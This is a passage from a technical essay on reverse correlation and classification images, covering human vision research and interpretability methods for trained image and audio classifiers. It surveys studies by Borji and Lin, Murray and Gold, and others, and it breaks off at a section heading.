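Psychologists encountered the same problem in people. An observer who doesn't know exactly where a faint target will appear has to monitor several places. In the MAX model, which Denis Pelli set out in 1985, the observer matches a template at each place and bases the decision on the largest response. Tjan and Nandy (2006), in *Classification images with uncertainty*, studied how to use classification images under these conditions. Their technique, signal clamping, averages the noise from trials that contained the target. When the target is at a place known to the experimenter, the template there is more likely to give the largest response, so the average contains more of that template and less of the others.

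*Visual detection under uncertainty operates via an early static, not late dynamic* (2010) calls uncertainty a "direct violation" of the linear-template assumption and finds that signal clamping recovers the underlying filter only in limited circumstances. The experiment used 27 vertical bars of random brightness. In more than 110,000 trials in total, ten observers had to say which of two brief displays contained an extra-bright bar. Coloured markers showed whether it could appear in 1, 3, 9 or 27 positions.

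The paper concludes that the MAX model is wrong for this task. It proposes that the visual system first distorts the brightness of each bar, for example exponentially, and then applies a template. The evidence comes from pairs of bars. Single bars would not have distinguished the simplest versions of the two models, in which each template covers one bar and the observer monitors $K$ bars. The MAX model gives each of these bars an average weight of $1/K$, while adding up their exponentials gives each an average weight of $e^{1/2}$, or about 1.65. Both first-order kernels are therefore flat across the monitored bars and differ only in height, and this difference can't be detected because the scale of a person's decision variable is unknown.

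The MAX model has had mixed success elsewhere. *Target Identification Under High Levels of Amplitude, Size, Orientation and Background Uncertainty* reports that a simple MAX observer failed to match people's pattern of hits and correct rejections when the target's orientation, its scale and the background all varied. An ideal observer and a modified MAX observer both matched that pattern.

#### Blending without a maximum

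A system can blend templates even if it doesn't choose the largest of several matches. In *What causes a neuron to spike?*, Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall (2003) applied reverse correlation to the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple model that adds up incoming current while some of the stored charge leaks away. When the charge reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the charge returns to zero. The correct template is therefore known in advance. It is a curve that fades exponentially into the past and is cut off at the previous spike, because current before that spike has no effect.

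The cut-off moves with every spike, so the model has a family of templates. The spike-triggered average combined these templates in proportion to how often each applied, and the result was not exponential and decayed at the wrong rate. Keeping only spikes that followed at least 75 milliseconds of silence removed most of the variation in the cut-off, but the average still did not match the exponential, because requiring silence also selected unusual stretches of current. Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall recovered the exponential from the covariance of the current before those isolated spikes. They could recognise the failures only because they already knew the correct answer, which an experimenter testing a trained classifier does not.

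### Ambiguity

Even a clear classification image that picks out the right pixels can be compatible with several different rules. Suppose the image for two pixels has equal positive weights, so that it points along (1, 1). The classifier might require both pixels to be positive, at least one to be positive, or their sum to be positive.

| Decision A when | Share of A decisions | $E[x_1 f]$ | Classification image | Decision for (2, −1) | Decision for (1, −2) |
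|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both pixels are positive | 25% | 0.199 | (1.06, 1.06) | B | B |
| either pixel is positive | 75% | 0.199 | (1.06, 1.06) | A | A |
| their sum is positive | 50% | 0.282 | (1.13, 1.13) | A | B |

For the first rule, the positive half of the bell curve for pixel 1 contributes $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$ to the average, and we halve this because pixel 2 is positive only half of the time. The second rule is the first with A and B exchanged and every sign reversed, which leaves $E[x_1 f]$ unchanged. For the third, the template of length 1 is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which gives $0.399/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.282$.

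The first two rules have identical classification images. The image for the sum is about 6% stronger, but an experimenter who doesn't already know the rule can't infer much from this difference.

The share of A decisions is different for each of these rules, but it doesn't reliably identify the rule because a constant inside the network can change it. A classifier that returns A when the sum exceeds 0.954 does so for 25% of probes, the same share as the classifier that needs both pixels. Yet the sum rule accepts (2, −0.5) and rejects (0.3, 0.3), while the rule that needs both pixels does the reverse.

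Even the small difference in strength disappears when we record logits instead of decisions. A network can implement the three rules by computing $\min(x_1, x_2)$, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ and $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, and deciding A when the result is positive. The gradient of the minimum and of the maximum is (1, 0) on half of the probes and (0, 1) on the other half, while the gradient of the mean is (0.5, 0.5) on all of them. All three have the same first-order kernel, (0.5, 0.5).

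Random masks have the same problem. If a mask reveals each of two features independently on half of the trials, the average difference between A and B masks is 2/3 at each feature, whether the classifier needs both features or either one alone is enough.

Such an image has only one number per pixel, so it can't show whether a classifier needs two features together or accepts either one. Suppose a face classifier's image shows both eyes. Covering one eye could reverse the decision if the classifier needs both, but might change nothing if it accepts either. People naturally read the image as a sum, in which a strong value at one pixel makes up for a weak value at another, so they would expect covering one eye to weaken the evidence by about half. Two chosen probes like those in the table would distinguish the rules, and so would the average of the product $x_1 x_2$ on A trials.

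### Gain control

Many neurons, and many layers in artificial networks, divide their output by the total activity of a group of units. Neuroscientists call this gain control. It keeps responses within a usable range when an image's brightness or contrast rises, but it also makes the weight of each input element depend on the values of the others.

In a minimal version, pixel 2 controls the gain of pixel 1:

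$$f = \frac{x_1}{1 + x_2^2}$$

The slope for pixel 1 is $1/(1 + x_2^2)$, which is 1 when pixel 2 is 0, 0.2 when pixel 2 is ±2, and 0.1 when it is ±3. Its average under unit Gaussian noise is 0.656. The slope for pixel 2 is positive as often as it is negative and averages to zero, so the first-order kernel is (0.656, 0).

This seems to describe a network that gives pixel 1 a fixed weight and ignores pixel 2. But if the network returns A whenever $f$ exceeds 0.5, pixel 1 has to exceed 0.5 when pixel 2 is 0, and 2.5 when pixel 2 is 2. With a threshold of zero, pixel 2 would have no effect on the decision, because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign. Whether pixel 2 matters therefore depends on a later stage's threshold, which can't be determined from the kernel computed from the logit.

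Schwartz and colleagues simulated a neuron of this type, with one filter driving the response and two others in the denominator suppressing it. They presented 250,000 stimuli and collected 30,444 spikes. The average of the stimuli that came before spikes recovered the driving filter, but the two suppressing filters appeared only in the variance of those stimuli.

### What the average still describes

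Murray, Bennett and Sekuler, in *Optimal methods for calculating classification images*, describe the method as estimating an observer's template by measuring the influence of each noise pixel on the responses. In a cascade, the result can still be treated as a map of average influence, but treating it as a template requires the assumption, which *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* calls "strong", that the observer uses a linear template.

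If a network ignores pixel $i$, and the noise in that pixel is independent of the rest, then $E[x_i f] = E[x_i]\,E[f] = 0$. A measured value that differs from zero by more than chance is therefore evidence that the network uses the pixel. With Gaussian noise, $E[x_i f]$ equals σ² times the average slope, where the slope is the change in $f$ per unit for a small increase in the pixel. The average slope for pixel 1 is 0.656 in the gain-control example. In the partly cancelling edge detector, the average slope is 0.1, although no individual probe has that slope. These averages depend on the noise level and starting image the experimenter chose.

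This guarantee is stronger than any that correlations on ordinary images can provide. Reimers and colleagues found seven small patterns that appeared in every picture of a box and in no picture of a cross. Their network used only one of them, which they could confirm by looking at its only template. But all seven correlated almost perfectly with its output, sharing at least 97.8% of the variance, because the patterns always occurred together. Pixels in independent noise don't vary together, so a pixel the network doesn't use can't correlate with the output just because it occurs alongside one that the network does use.

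The first-order kernel also remains the best linear fit to the logit under that noise, however many stages the network has, but the quality of the fit varies enormously. With unit noise, the fit accounts for a fraction of the logit's variance equal to the kernel's squared length divided by the variance of $f$.

| Decision variable | First-order kernel | Variance the linear summary accounts for |
|---|---|---|
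| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | (0.5, 0.5) | 100% |
| $x_1/(1 + x_2^2)$ | (0.656, 0) | 86% |
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ or $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | (0.5, 0.5) | 73% |
| $\max(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4)$ | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 51% |
| $\lvert x_1 + x_2\rvert - \lvert x_1 - x_2\rvert$ | (0, 0) | 0% |

The share can be high even when the kernel omits a pixel that matters. The gain-control network reaches 86% with a kernel that omits one of its two inputs. A low share doesn't prove that the network combines several templates, because a single template followed by a ReLU with its cutoff at zero also scores 73%, even though its kernel points in exactly the right direction.

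## Why does the result change with the noise and the starting image?

The first-order kernel is the average gradient over the probes, so it depends on the probe distribution as well as on the classifier. For a one-stage classifier with an increasing nonlinearity, changing the level of Gaussian noise changes the kernel's length but not its direction. In a cascade of stages, changing the starting image or increasing the noise changes which gradients are averaged, and this can change the kernel's direction too.

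### Changing the spread of the noise

Take a system with a single input and the response $f = x - x^3/3$, which rises between −1 and +1 and falls everywhere else. Its slope is $1 - x^2$. Under Gaussian noise centred on zero, $x^2$ averages σ², so the kernel is

$$E[f'(x)] = 1 - \sigma^2$$

| σ | First-order kernel | Variance the linear summary accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | over 99.9% |
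| 0.5 | 0.75 | 93% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | −3 | 46% |

With σ = 0.5, nearly all the probes land on the rising part of the response curve. With σ = 2, about 62% land on the falling parts, which get steeper further out. An experimenter using σ = 0.5 would therefore report that raising the input raises the response, while one using σ = 2 would report that it lowers the response, and both would be right for the probes they used. At σ = 1 the kernel is zero, even though the response depends only on this input.

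A network can behave in the same way without computing a cubic. Four ReLU units can produce a response whose slope is +1 for inputs between −1 and +1 and −1 elsewhere. The kernel for this response is 0.91 at σ = 0.5 and −0.23 at σ = 2.

The sign can also depend on what the experimenter records. Suppose the system with the cubic response returns A when $f$ is above zero. The classification image from these decisions changes sign at a σ of about 1.47, while the kernel from the values of $f$ changes sign at 1. At σ = 1.2, the same trials give a kernel of −0.44 and a classification image of +0.56. They differ because probes far from zero produce very large values of $f$, which dominate the kernel, but each probe counts as only one decision in the classification image.

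With more than one pixel, changing the noise level σ can change the pixels' relative weights in the kernel. If $f = x_1 - x_1^3/3 + x_2/2$, the kernel is $(1 - \sigma^2,\ 0.5)$. Pixel 1 has more weight than pixel 2 at σ = 0.5 and no weight at σ = 1. At σ = 2, it has six times the weight of pixel 2, with the opposite sign.

Physiologists have often found that a neuron's measured filter changes when they switch from artificial to natural images, and they have explained this as adaptation by the neuron. xcorr points out that a fixed nonlinear neuron could produce the same change. The effect isn't always large, though. When Borji and Lin increased the proportion of noise in their two-digit experiments, the averaged picture faded but kept its general shape.

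### Changing the starting image

For the response $f = x_1 x_2$, the slope for each pixel is the value of the other pixel. If the experimenter adds noise to a starting image $(b_1, b_2)$, the kernel is

$$E[\nabla f] = (b_2,\ b_1)$$

at every noise level. Noise alone is centred on (0, 0) and gives a blank picture. The starting image (1, 0) gives (0, 1), which reveals that pixel 2 matters. Pixel 1 still gets a zero, but only because pixel 2 is zero in that starting image.

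The starting image (2, 1) gives the kernel (1, 2), so pixel 2 appears to count twice as much as pixel 1. Starting from (1, 2) gives the reverse. Neither kernel is a template, because the network treats the two pixels identically. For a starting image $b$ and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the linear summary accounts for a fraction $|b|^2/(|b|^2 + \sigma^2)$ of the variance. For the starting image (1, 0), this is 50% at σ = 1 and 99% at σ = 0.1.

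Physiologists have used a starting image in this way to study complex cells, whose average stimulus before a spike is blank. xcorr describes a 1978 experiment by Movshon and colleagues, who kept one line at the centre of the cell's field and measured the effect of a second line. If a cell squares the output of a single filter $w$, its kernel around a starting image $b$ is $2(w \cdot b)\,w$. This is zero for noise alone and proportional to $w$ for any starting image that drives the filter. The standard model has two squared filters, and its kernel is

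$$2(w_1 \cdot b)\,w_1 + 2(w_2 \cdot b)\,w_2$$

The experimenter's choice of $b$ therefore determines how much of each filter appears in the result.

### Local and global readings

When the noise is very weak, the kernel is close to the gradient at the starting image, so it describes how the response would change if that image changed slightly. With strong noise, the kernel is an average over a large region of possible inputs.

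Testing only small changes to the starting image can miss an effect that needs a larger one. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ outputs zero until $x$ exceeds 1. With noise centred on $x = 0$, its kernel is effectively zero at σ = 0.1 but 0.16 at σ = 1. xcorr gives a more extreme example, $e^{-1/x^2}$, whose derivatives at zero are all zero. Every term of its Taylor series there is therefore zero, but a polynomial fitted over a range of inputs can still approximate the function.

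A linear model that fits well near the starting image may reveal little about how the network behaves elsewhere. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (2020) notes that fitting is trivial when the neighbourhood is a single point, and that functions that are hard to explain locally need extremely small neighbourhoods.

Averaging local kernels from many images doesn't necessarily produce a good global description. For $f = x_1 x_2$, the starting images (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give the kernels (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which are each informative but average to (0, 0).

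Strong noise is also a poor way to search for small changes that would reverse a decision. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) reports that image classifiers can withstand large random noise and still be vulnerable to small changes designed to mislead them. For example, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Adding independent noise with standard deviation σ to each value moves the image a total distance of about 388σ, but typically only about σ in any one direction. If the border between two classes is flat and lies 5σ away, a designed change of length 5σ can reach it, while random noise 78 times as long crosses it in only about 3 trials in 10 million. An experimenter who records only decisions would conclude that the noise has no effect on the classifier, unless they start with an image closer to the border.

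### SmoothGrad, LIME and evolution strategies

Machine-learning researchers use several methods that amount to reverse correlation around one input. SmoothGrad makes many noisy copies of an image, computes the network's gradient for each, and averages the gradients. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs for altered copies of an input, usually giving more weight to copies close to the original.

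Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that SmoothGrad and a version of LIME converge on the same answer. If $a$ is a noisy copy drawn from a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma$ centred on the input, both give

$$\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$$

This is the first-order kernel around that input. The proof for SmoothGrad uses the Gaussian identity that underlies reverse correlation. The result applies to a simplified version of LIME that draws Gaussian noise, weights all copies equally and fits a plain linear model. The standard implementation also sorts input values into bins before fitting, which the proof doesn't cover.

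SmoothGrad has an advantage when the experimenter can compute gradients, because each gradient contains a slope for every pixel, while each output is a single number. Agarwal and colleagues derived bounds on the number of samples each method needs, which grow with the logarithm of the number of pixels $d$ for SmoothGrad and as $d \ln d$ for the LIME variant. In experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than these bounds, and SmoothGrad converged faster. Agarwal and colleagues also proved that nearby starting images give similar kernels if the network's gradient is bounded, and that this guarantee gets weaker as the noise gets smaller.

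Evolution strategies use the same response-weighted average as reverse correlation, as xcorr notes, but they use it for optimisation. The algorithm draws Gaussian samples $z$ around a current point $\mu$, averages $(z - \mu)f(z)/\sigma^2$, and moves $\mu$ in that direction. It only needs a direction for its next step and measures a new one after moving, so it doesn't matter much that the kernel changes from place to place. That change is a serious problem for someone who wants one picture of the whole network.

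*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) puts eight explanation methods into a common framework. Each method fits a linear model to the network, but they differ in how they alter the input and measure error. SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise, and its result approaches the ordinary gradient as the noise shrinks to zero. Integrated Gradients multiplies the whole input by a random number between 0 and 1. LIME and KernelSHAP switch parts of the input on and off at random, which makes them closer to bubbles than to additive noise.

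Han and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least as large as the worst error of the best linear model over all inputs. The theorem follows almost directly from the network being nonlinear, and the second neighbourhood might contain only inputs that nobody would give the network. But it means that researchers can't say which explanation is best without saying which inputs they want to explain.

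### Probes unlike the training data

People who use image classifiers usually want to know how they process photographs. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values in photographs but are unrelated in white noise. A network could use one template $w$ for smooth images and another, $v$, for rough ones. Reverse correlation with white noise would then recover $v$ perfectly, even though the network never uses $v$ on photographs.

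Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a network with this kind of switch in *Don't trust your eyes*, a study of feature visualisations, which are synthetic images optimised to produce a strong response in part of a network. They added a small circuit to the image classifier Inception-V1. The circuit distinguished natural images from synthetic ones with 99.49% accuracy and sent them along different paths. The visualisations could then show an arbitrary picture, such as the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

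They also compared how strongly each unit in an unmodified Inception-V1 responded to photographs of a class, such as crocodiles, and to the synthetic image optimised for that class. Through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, the two sets of responses differed about as much as responses to photographs of unrelated classes do. The two sets became more similar in later layers.

Some units never responded to any photograph in the ImageNet training set. These silent units made up 4.36% of the units in ResNet-18 and 2.28% in ResNet-50. If noise activates a silent unit, that unit can affect the kernel even though it contributed nothing on the training images. Inception-V1 had only 11 silent units, so they can't explain much of the difference there.

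Geirhos and colleagues showed that a network can assign an optimised image to the expected class while processing it differently from real examples of that class. A correct label for a classification image is therefore weak evidence that the network processes it as it would a real example. The study did not test white noise, so its results don't show how well a white-noise kernel describes the network's behaviour on photographs.

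An experimenter with access to the network's internal activity can check how much the noise disrupts it. *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision* gives one way to do this, using VGG-19, another image classifier. The researchers correlated each layer's response to a clean image with its response to the same image under increasing noise, and found the noise level at which the correlation fell to 0.5. A reverse correlation result obtained by adding noise to a photograph would be more relevant to the photograph itself if the noise stayed well below that level.

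### Additive noise, masks and noise shaped like the data

Researchers can make probes more like the training data by confining the noise to the data's main components, the patterns along which the examples vary most. Borji and Lin did this for handwritten digits by describing each of 60,000 training images as a sum of 960 wave-like patches. They reduced the patch weights to 250 components, which accounted for 96.1% of the weights' variance, and generated probes by choosing random values for those components.

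With noise restricted to the 250 components, about 3,200 trials give the same precision as 10,000 trials with independent noise in all 784 pixels, provided the components contain everything in the template and have equal noise variance. The components capture 96.1% of the variation in the digits, but the network could rely on a pattern that varies little between examples, and these probes would never test it.

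Structured noise can also make a result look more convincing than it should. Unless the experimenter corrects for the noise correlations, the average takes on some of the data's appearance. With structured noise, Borji and Lin's averages looked more like the digits and worked better as digit templates, but they worked slightly worse on the CIFAR-10 photographs. In the extreme case, if an experimenter used real digits as probes, the average of everything labelled 3 would look like a 3 for any reasonably accurate classifier, whatever features it used.

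| Probe | What the average reflects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian noise added to an image | Average slope for each pixel around that image | Behaviour far from that image |
| Noise in the data's main components | Average slopes along those components | Any pattern outside them |
| A mask with a few holes | Which visible parts are associated with a decision | Pixels that are zero in the image, and details smaller than a hole |
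| Mild random scaling of each pixel | Average slope multiplied by the pixel's value | Pixels that are zero in the image |

Experimenters can also restrict noise to a region they already suspect is important. This takes fewer trials because they don't test the rest of the image. *Reinterpreting Behavioral Receptive Fields* reports an experiment on human vision that put noise only in the parts of a shape that observers fill in mentally. One effect appeared after 1,200 trials per condition with six people, almost a tenfold improvement on earlier studies.

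### The dispute over bubbles

Gosselin and Schyns introduced bubbles in 2001 to find which parts of an image help an observer give the right answer. Murray and Gold objected that the method recovers less information than additive noise and can also change how people do the task. For a linear observer distinguishing two images $I_X$ and $I_Y$, they showed that the expected bubbles image is

$$u + v\; b * b * \big(T \circ (I_X - I_Y)\big)$$

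Here $T$ is the template, $\circ$ multiplies matching pixels, and $b *$ blurs the result with the shape of one hole. The constants $u$ and $v$ depend on the observer's performance. An experimenter who knows $T$ from a classification image can calculate the bubbles image. The reverse calculation fails wherever the two stimulus images are identical, because $T$ is multiplied by zero there. Murray and Gold add that bubbles may seem to need fewer trials only because the result is so blurred, and that additive noise without fine detail might need just as few.

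Murray and Gold's experiment used four discs, each with a wedge cut out. In one condition the wedges faced inwards, so that people saw an illusory square, and a slight rotation of the wedges made it look fat or thin. In the other, all the wedges faced the same way and no square appeared. Earlier experiments with additive noise had found that people used only one disc in the second condition. When Murray and Gold showed the discs through about 30 small holes, all three of their observers used two or three discs. They suggest that the observers used whichever fragment happened to be visible.

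In the illusory-square condition, the earlier observers had used whole sides of the square, including the empty gaps between discs. A bubbles image is always blank in those gaps because covering an empty area changes nothing. The two experiments used different people and slightly different discs, and three observers is a small sample. However, five more people had shown the same result with additive noise, and Murray and Gold had repeated it with discs much closer to those in the bubbles experiment.

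Gosselin and Schyns defended the method in *No troubles with bubbles*. Murray and Gold (2004), in *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns*, report and answer their main arguments:

- **The linear observer is too simple a model.** Murray and Gold agree that it is incomplete, but say that many nonlinear systems are approximately linear over a narrow range of images, and that nobody had analysed bubbles rigorously for a more complex observer.
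- **Single-pixel holes would recover the template.** The experimenter could divide the result by the known difference between the two images. Murray and Gold reply that this is impossible where the difference is zero and greatly magnifies chance error where it is small. People often do use such places.
- **People used similar strategies with both methods in a face-identification task.** Murray and Gold dispute how Gosselin and Schyns calculated the classification image. They also say that one task without a change in strategy can't refute another task with one.
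- **People often see partly covered objects in everyday life.** Murray and Gold answer that people don't normally identify faces through 25 small, randomly placed holes.

The two sides agreed more about how to improve the method. Gosselin and Schyns argued that bubbles disrupt people only if the holes are too large, and reported an experiment with 400 to 700 very small ones. Murray and Gold accepted that many tiny holes would help, but proposed multiplying each pixel by a random value with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.1, which leaves the whole image visible. They had shown that bubbles can change people's strategies, but not how often this happens, and they hadn't yet shown that their own method would preserve those strategies.

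Masking parts of an image can change which units are active in a trained network, even though the network doesn't choose a new strategy. Suppose a network outputs the largest of four feature values and returns A if it is above 1. In the full image, the values are 3, 2, 2 and 2. Weak additive noise gives the kernel (1, 0, 0, 0) because only the first feature affects the output. If random masks reveal each feature independently, any visible feature is enough for decision A, so all four get equal weight. This resembles the change in Murray and Gold's observers from using one disc to using several.

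In this network, additive noise shows which feature determines the response to the full image, and masks show which features would be sufficient if others were missing. Neither result can be predicted from the other, so Murray and Gold's argument that a classification image makes bubbles unnecessary doesn't extend from linear observers to deep networks. Mildly scaling each pixel would pick out the same feature as additive noise here, with weights proportional to (3, 0, 0, 0).

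### What to report about the probes

Researchers should report the starting image, the network's output for it, and the shape and standard deviation of the noise. They should give the standard deviation on a stated pixel scale, since networks often rescale their inputs, and say how many values they clipped. If the noise is correlated or confined to certain components, they should also explain how they generated it and whether they corrected the average for its covariance. The result also depends on the number of probes, how they split between decisions, and whether the average used decisions or logits.

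Studies such as *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces* already give several of these details. *Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis* also states that the researchers used 100 probes for each available frame of data.

Repeating the experiment with half and twice the noise's standard deviation, and with several starting images, would show how much the result depends on these choices. If a logit comes from one template followed by one nonlinearity, its Gaussian kernels all lie along the same line, apart from chance error. Kernels that point in clearly different directions rule out that explanation, and researchers should publish them separately instead of averaging them into one picture.

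## What has reverse correlation found in trained networks, and how can the result be checked?

Borji and Lin averaged the noise images that trained classifiers assigned to each class, then used the averages as templates to classify real images. On small images, the templates did much better than chance but far worse than the original classifiers. The scores don't directly measure how nonlinear those classifiers are, because the test itself causes part of the drop in accuracy.

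### Averaged noise as digit templates

Borji and Lin's main experiment used a convolutional network that classified 99.2% of handwritten test digits correctly. They gave it a million white-noise images of 28 by 28 pixels and averaged the images it assigned to each digit. They could easily recognise the digits 0 to 7 in the averages. When they fed the ten averages back to the network, it gave nine of them the expected label but classified the average for 8 as a 2, even though it had labelled most of the noise images 8.

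To measure how much information the averages carried, the researchers multiplied each test digit by each average, pixel by pixel, summed the products, and chose the class with the largest total. They did the same for logistic regression, a linear classifier with one template and one constant per class.

| What classified the digits | Correct |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.2% |
| Logistic regression | 92.5% |
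| Logistic regression's weights, without its constants | 83.8% |
| Mean training image of each digit | 63.1% |
| Averaged white noise from logistic regression | 47.6% |
| Averaged structured noise from the convolutional network | 35.5% |
| Averaged white noise from the convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Guessing | 10% |

### The linear classifier loses accuracy too

Logistic regression fell from 92.5% to 47.6% even though it has no hidden layers, so something other than depth must account for that loss. The network's fall from 99.2% to 25.8% may therefore reflect more than what a linear summary misses in a deep network.

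Logistic regression's accuracy is 92.5% with its weights and constants and 83.8% with the weights alone, so leaving out the constants accounts for about nine points of the drop. Replacing the weights with averaged noise accounts for the other 36 points. With ten classes, each average mixes differences between templates, so it would not match the weights even after unlimited trials.

The noise images were also spread very unevenly over the classes. Borji and Lin tested a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, with a million structured noise images. The network put 484,047 of them in one class, 203 in another and 3 in a third, so the average image for the third class is mostly the result of chance.

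The average for a class becomes unreliable when few probes are assigned to it. Suppose a linear classifier assigns a probe to a class when the probe's match to one template, spread evenly over 784 pixels, exceeds a threshold. The values in the average are about 20 times the chance error if 100,000 of a million probes pass, but only 1.4 times if 100 pass. The simple product test weights both averages equally.

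Recording logits would have avoided most of this loss for logistic regression. A million noise images would then recover all ten templates almost perfectly, even for classes the model rarely chose. For the convolutional network, stacked nonlinear stages probably explain some of the extra loss. The difference between noise and digits might also explain some of it, since that difference matters to a network that uses different templates for different inputs, but not to a linear classifier. The two scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

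Whether an average image looks like a digit is a poor guide to how accurately it classifies digits. The averages from logistic regression don't look like digits, yet they classified nearly twice as many digits correctly as the recognisable averages from the convolutional network. Borji and Lin suggest that convolutional networks may extract features as human vision does, since their averages make sense to people. A simpler explanation is that a convolutional network's averages are smoother because it applies the same small templates everywhere and pools neighbouring values, whereas logistic regression learns a separate weight for every pixel.

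### Photographs and classes that no noise reached

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, averages from a million white-noise images classified 23.7% of test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Mean training images scored 28.7%, so the white-noise averages came close to a weak baseline. Averages from structured noise scored 21.7% on CIFAR-10 and 41.2% on the clothing pictures.

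The method did much worse on ImageNet, whose photographs belong to 1,000 categories. Borji and Lin gave each of seven pretrained networks a million structured noise images of 32 by 32 pixels, then used the resulting averages to classify 50,000 photographs. Random guessing would get about 50 right, give or take 7.

| Network | Photographs classified correctly | Classes without a noise image |
|---|---|---|
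| ResNet152 | 90 | 564 |
| ResNet101 | 76 | 539 |
| DenseNet201 | 59 | 998 |
| SqueezeNet | 52 | 999 |
| GoogLeNet | 51 | 999 |
| MNASNet | 41 | 922 |
| VGG-19 | 37 | 994 |

Only the two ResNets were clearly above chance, and they still assigned no images to more than half of the classes. SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet each put all one million images in a single class. A class with no images has no average, so the experiment can't show what the network uses to recognise it.

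Borji and Lin expect more samples to help, but the networks might assign a million more images from the same distribution to the same few classes. They also note that the networks were trained on images of 224 by 224 pixels, and suggest retraining them at the smaller size of the noise images or using larger noise images. Data on a class of interest would accumulate much faster if the probes started from a photograph near the border of that class, or if the experimenter recorded the class's logit, which has a value for every probe.

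### Networks with a planted answer

The researchers also tested the method on a case where they knew what it should find. They drew a small x in the top-left corner of half the training images of 0 and relabelled them as 1. The network trained on this data performed almost perfectly on clean digits but classified every 0 that had the x as a 1. Its averaged noise showed a strong response in the corner where the x had been.

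The result was the same for a similar mark on images of 8 relabelled as 9, and for an H on photographs of birds relabelled as cats. The average gradient over the digit training images also showed the marks, but less clearly.

This is better evidence than a resemblance to digits because the researchers put the feature there themselves. It is also a favourable case, because the mark was always in the same place and always pushed towards the same class, so its effects added up in the average. If the mark could appear anywhere, the averages would spread it over all those positions. The researchers could also compare the result with averages from an untampered network, which someone inspecting an unfamiliar network might not have.

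Reverse correlation can also be checked on individual first-layer units, because their trained weights are known. Borji and Lin averaged a million random patterns, weighting each by how strongly the unit responded to it. For first-layer units, the averages matched the trained weights, as the theory predicts for units that apply one template and one nonlinearity. In the CIFAR-10 network, they had to replace ReLU with a smooth S-shaped function because some units with ReLU gave no usable result. Averages for deeper units showed oriented edges and other structure, but these units combine several earlier ones, so there is no single set of pixel weights to compare the averages with.

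### Adding the average to an image

If a classification image shows what makes a network favour a class, adding it to an input should make the network more likely to choose that class. Borji and Lin mixed the averaged noise for a target digit into test digits and into fresh noise, and measured how often the network chose the target.

| Share of the mixture taken by the added image | Averaged noise in a digit | Averaged noise in fresh noise | Mean digit in a digit |
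|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 10.2% | 20.7% | 28.0% |
| 80% | 21.4% | 66.6% | 99.4% |
| 90% | 58.7% | 74.3% | 100% |

The averages pushed decisions in the expected direction, but they had to make up most of the image to change the network's decision on many digits. They worked better in noise, where the researchers had measured them. A digit activates different units than noise does, so the slopes can be different.

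### Voices after sleep loss

*Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis* applied reverse correlation to support vector machines rather than neural networks. Twenty-two women read aloud from a novel before and after two nights with no more than three hours of sleep. The researchers cut the recordings into 15-second pieces, described each piece with 22,528 measurements of how its sound energy varied over time and frequency, and trained the classifiers to tell "before" from "after". The classifiers scored a recording by its similarity to stored examples, so they were nonlinear but had no stacked layers.

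A classifier trained on one speaker's recordings averaged 86% accuracy on other recordings from that speaker, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier for the whole group reached 77% when its training data included every speaker, but only 56% on a speaker left out of the training data.

The researchers retrained each classifier on 50 random selections of the data and compared the resulting pictures. The average correlation between pictures was 0.91 for individual speakers but 0.20 for the group, and the researchers declined to interpret the group picture.

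The correlation of 0.91 shows that the pictures are repeatable, but not that they describe the classifiers correctly, because a misleading average can be just as repeatable. Some of the agreement also comes from the design. Each selection contained 75% of the recordings, so any two shared most of their training data, and all the pictures for a speaker were combinations of the same 30 components.

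The individual pictures differed mainly in vocal timbre and in the slow changes in loudness that give speech its rhythm. Some classifiers relied on these loudness changes. Less variation in loudness pointed to sleep loss for some women, which fits the old idea that tired people speak in a flat voice, but more variation pointed to it for others.

The women's ratings of their own sleepiness correlated moderately with the rhythm difference (−0.44) but not significantly with timbre. Since the classifiers never received these ratings, this suggests that the pictures contain real information about the speakers. But the evidence is weak. The study had 22 people, and the researchers' Bayesian analysis favoured a correlation with rhythm by only 1.34 to 1.

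The researchers had introduced their version of the technique in an earlier paper, where they applied it to a convolutional network that reads digits, a support vector machine that separates speech from music, and a random forest that identifies sleep stages by combining the votes of many decision trees. They reported that it matched leading explanation methods for convolutional networks. This agreement is limited evidence, since some of those methods compute the same average slopes and would share the same errors.

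### Testing chosen features instead

Reverse correlation is most useful when the experimenter doesn't know which features to test. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) instead tested attributes chosen in advance, such as age, using CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. The study varied these attributes in faces and compared CLIP's representation of each face with its representation of phrases from two psychological theories of how people judge others.

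They found that CLIP infers character from faces much as people do. They also found a previously unreported pattern of bias, and suggest that uncontrolled differences between ordinary photographs had hidden it. An experimenter could run reverse correlation on CLIP by adding noise to a face and using CLIP's score for how well the noisy face matches a phrase as the decision variable. This would give an average slope for each pixel, which might not reveal how CLIP responds to something as complex as age.

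### Predicting decisions on new probes

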